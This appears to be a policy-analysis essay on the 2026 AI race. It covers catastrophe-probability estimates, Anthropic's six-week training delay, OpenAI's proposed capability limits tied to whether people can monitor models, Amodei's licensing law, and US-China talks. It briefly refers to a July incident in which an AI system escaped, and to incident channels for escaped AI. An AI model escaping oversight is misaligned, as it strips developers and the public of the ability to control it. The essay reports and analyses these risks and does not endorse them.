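Gan's formulas imply that raising the safety share to 25% would lower the chance of catastrophe to about 46% if the developers kept research at 50% of their compute, compared with 53.6% if they raced harder.

The last row probably exaggerates this response. A developer that spent 25% of its compute on safety and 75% on research would have none left to serve customers. The developers in Gan's model accept this because they earn nothing from customers during the race. Real companies need that income, so they would be less able to speed up. But even with no acceleration, the figure is 46%, more than ten times the 4.1% under a common rule.

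Gan's calculation doesn't cover how well the audits would work. They might prevent another escape like the one in July, which would matter even if the race went on at the same speed. A failed audit could also slow a developer down by forcing it to stop training, but the Accord doesn't require developers to stop.

In November, six countries and ten companies made another voluntary pledge. The companies, which include Anthropic, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral, agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems that go wrong. The U.S. and Chinese governments did not sign, and neither did Google or Meta, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. BetaKit adds that it isn't clear how anyone will enforce the pledge.

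### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would postpone the first stage of training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He said no incident had prompted the decision and that the company would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied with its safety progress by January (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026).

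Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects. The company has also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

This six-week delay is the strongest evidence in 2026 that a developer will hold back even if it has had no accident of its own and no promise from its rivals. Amodei called six weeks substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The delay would use up 12% to 23% of a lead of that size over China. A company that waited only when it was far ahead might not have delayed at all.

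The sacrifice looks smaller in Gan's main scenario, where a developer that finishes six weeks after two equally advanced rivals has about a 31% chance of winning the prize, instead of 33%. The benefit is also small. One developer's delay would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 74%, and the same delay by all three would lower it to about 72%.

Some of the work also benefits Anthropic directly. The company is building restricted computing clusters that make its models and research methods harder to steal. Better security protects its lead, so even a purely selfish company might have accepted part of the delay. The added security could also make Anthropic's progress harder for rivals to see, which would matter if they were using what they could observe to decide whether to slow down too.

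Anthropic had been speeding up before the delay. Earlier in November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, largely with the help of AI. At that rate, the company could delay one training run by six weeks and still progress faster than it had in 2025.

Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9% on the day of the announcement, 11 days after they began trading. The rise may reflect other news, but it is some reason to doubt that shareholders will always object to a short delay. They might react differently to a long delay that made the company lose its lead.

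### Limits set by companies or by law

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and Greg Brockman called for the industry-wide limits on superintelligence described earlier, but OpenAI did not respond with a delay of its own. Under their proposal, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before passing each capability threshold. They proposed that the first threshold depend on whether people can reliably monitor what a model is doing, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

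OpenAI proposes to measure capability partly by perplexity, a measure of text prediction for which it has published its own figures. Better models have lower perplexity. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely continuations.

Jakub Pachocki, who proposed the idea on 22 November, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between developers. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* explains that perplexity also doesn't capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A limit on perplexity alone could therefore push developers to compete on reasoning instead, as the 1922 limits on battleships pushed navies to build cruisers. OpenAI calculates its figures with internal code, so outsiders can't check them.

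The proposal leaves out most of what would make it binding. Diario TI notes that OpenAI doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules. Altman and Brockman write that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. A developer with this preference would refuse to build a dangerous system even if its rivals were racing. But OpenAI also wants common standards so that a cautious developer doesn't fall behind, which suggests that rivals' behaviour still affects how cautious it is willing to be.

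Amodei wants the government to set the limits. His second essay outlines a law under which public agencies or licensed testers could block a company from training or deploying a model. Developers would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successor. If each generation normally took six months to build and depended entirely on the previous model's help, a 90-day wait would stretch the cycle to about nine months.

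A wait that applied to every developer would remove much of the fear of being overtaken. It would restrain the leader most, since the developer with the best AI researcher gains the most from using it immediately. But regulators would have to decide which models were "much more capable", and a company could try to avoid the wait by improving its models in many small steps.

By the end of November, both companies had come to support limits on capability, and OpenAI's willingness to publish sensitive figures gives rivals a little more information. But supporting a future limit is much easier than accepting one, and neither proposal required either company to slow down in the meantime.

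### China

Amodei's second essay describes a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. In his commentary on the essay, thezvi asks him to say whether he would want a pause that included everyone, and presumes he would not. If he would, the main obstacle is trust. If he would still prefer to continue, better verification can't persuade him to pause, though it could help him agree to a slower pace.

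The American and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI. After a summit between President Trump and President Xi, the United States announced on 25 September that the two countries would set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and hold a dialogue on superintelligence. The Chinese government described this more modestly as a dialogue on AI. The two governments planned another exchange by November.

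An incident channel between two governments could stop one from mistaking an escaped AI system for a deliberate attack by the other. It doesn't limit what either may build, so it leaves the race and the commitment problem largely unchanged.

Amodei wants to combine coordination on safety with continued export controls, which restrict China's access to advanced chips. The controls protect the American lead but give China less reason to accept a limit on speed. In Stafford and Trager's model, a laggard gives up racing in return for a share of the leader's discoveries. Amodei would ask China to slow down while the United States withheld both its chips and its best methods, so China would mainly gain a lower risk of catastrophe. That might be enough if the Chinese government thought the danger was very great. If it didn't, it could see the agreement as a way of making its inferiority permanent,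 as Japan came to see the naval limits.
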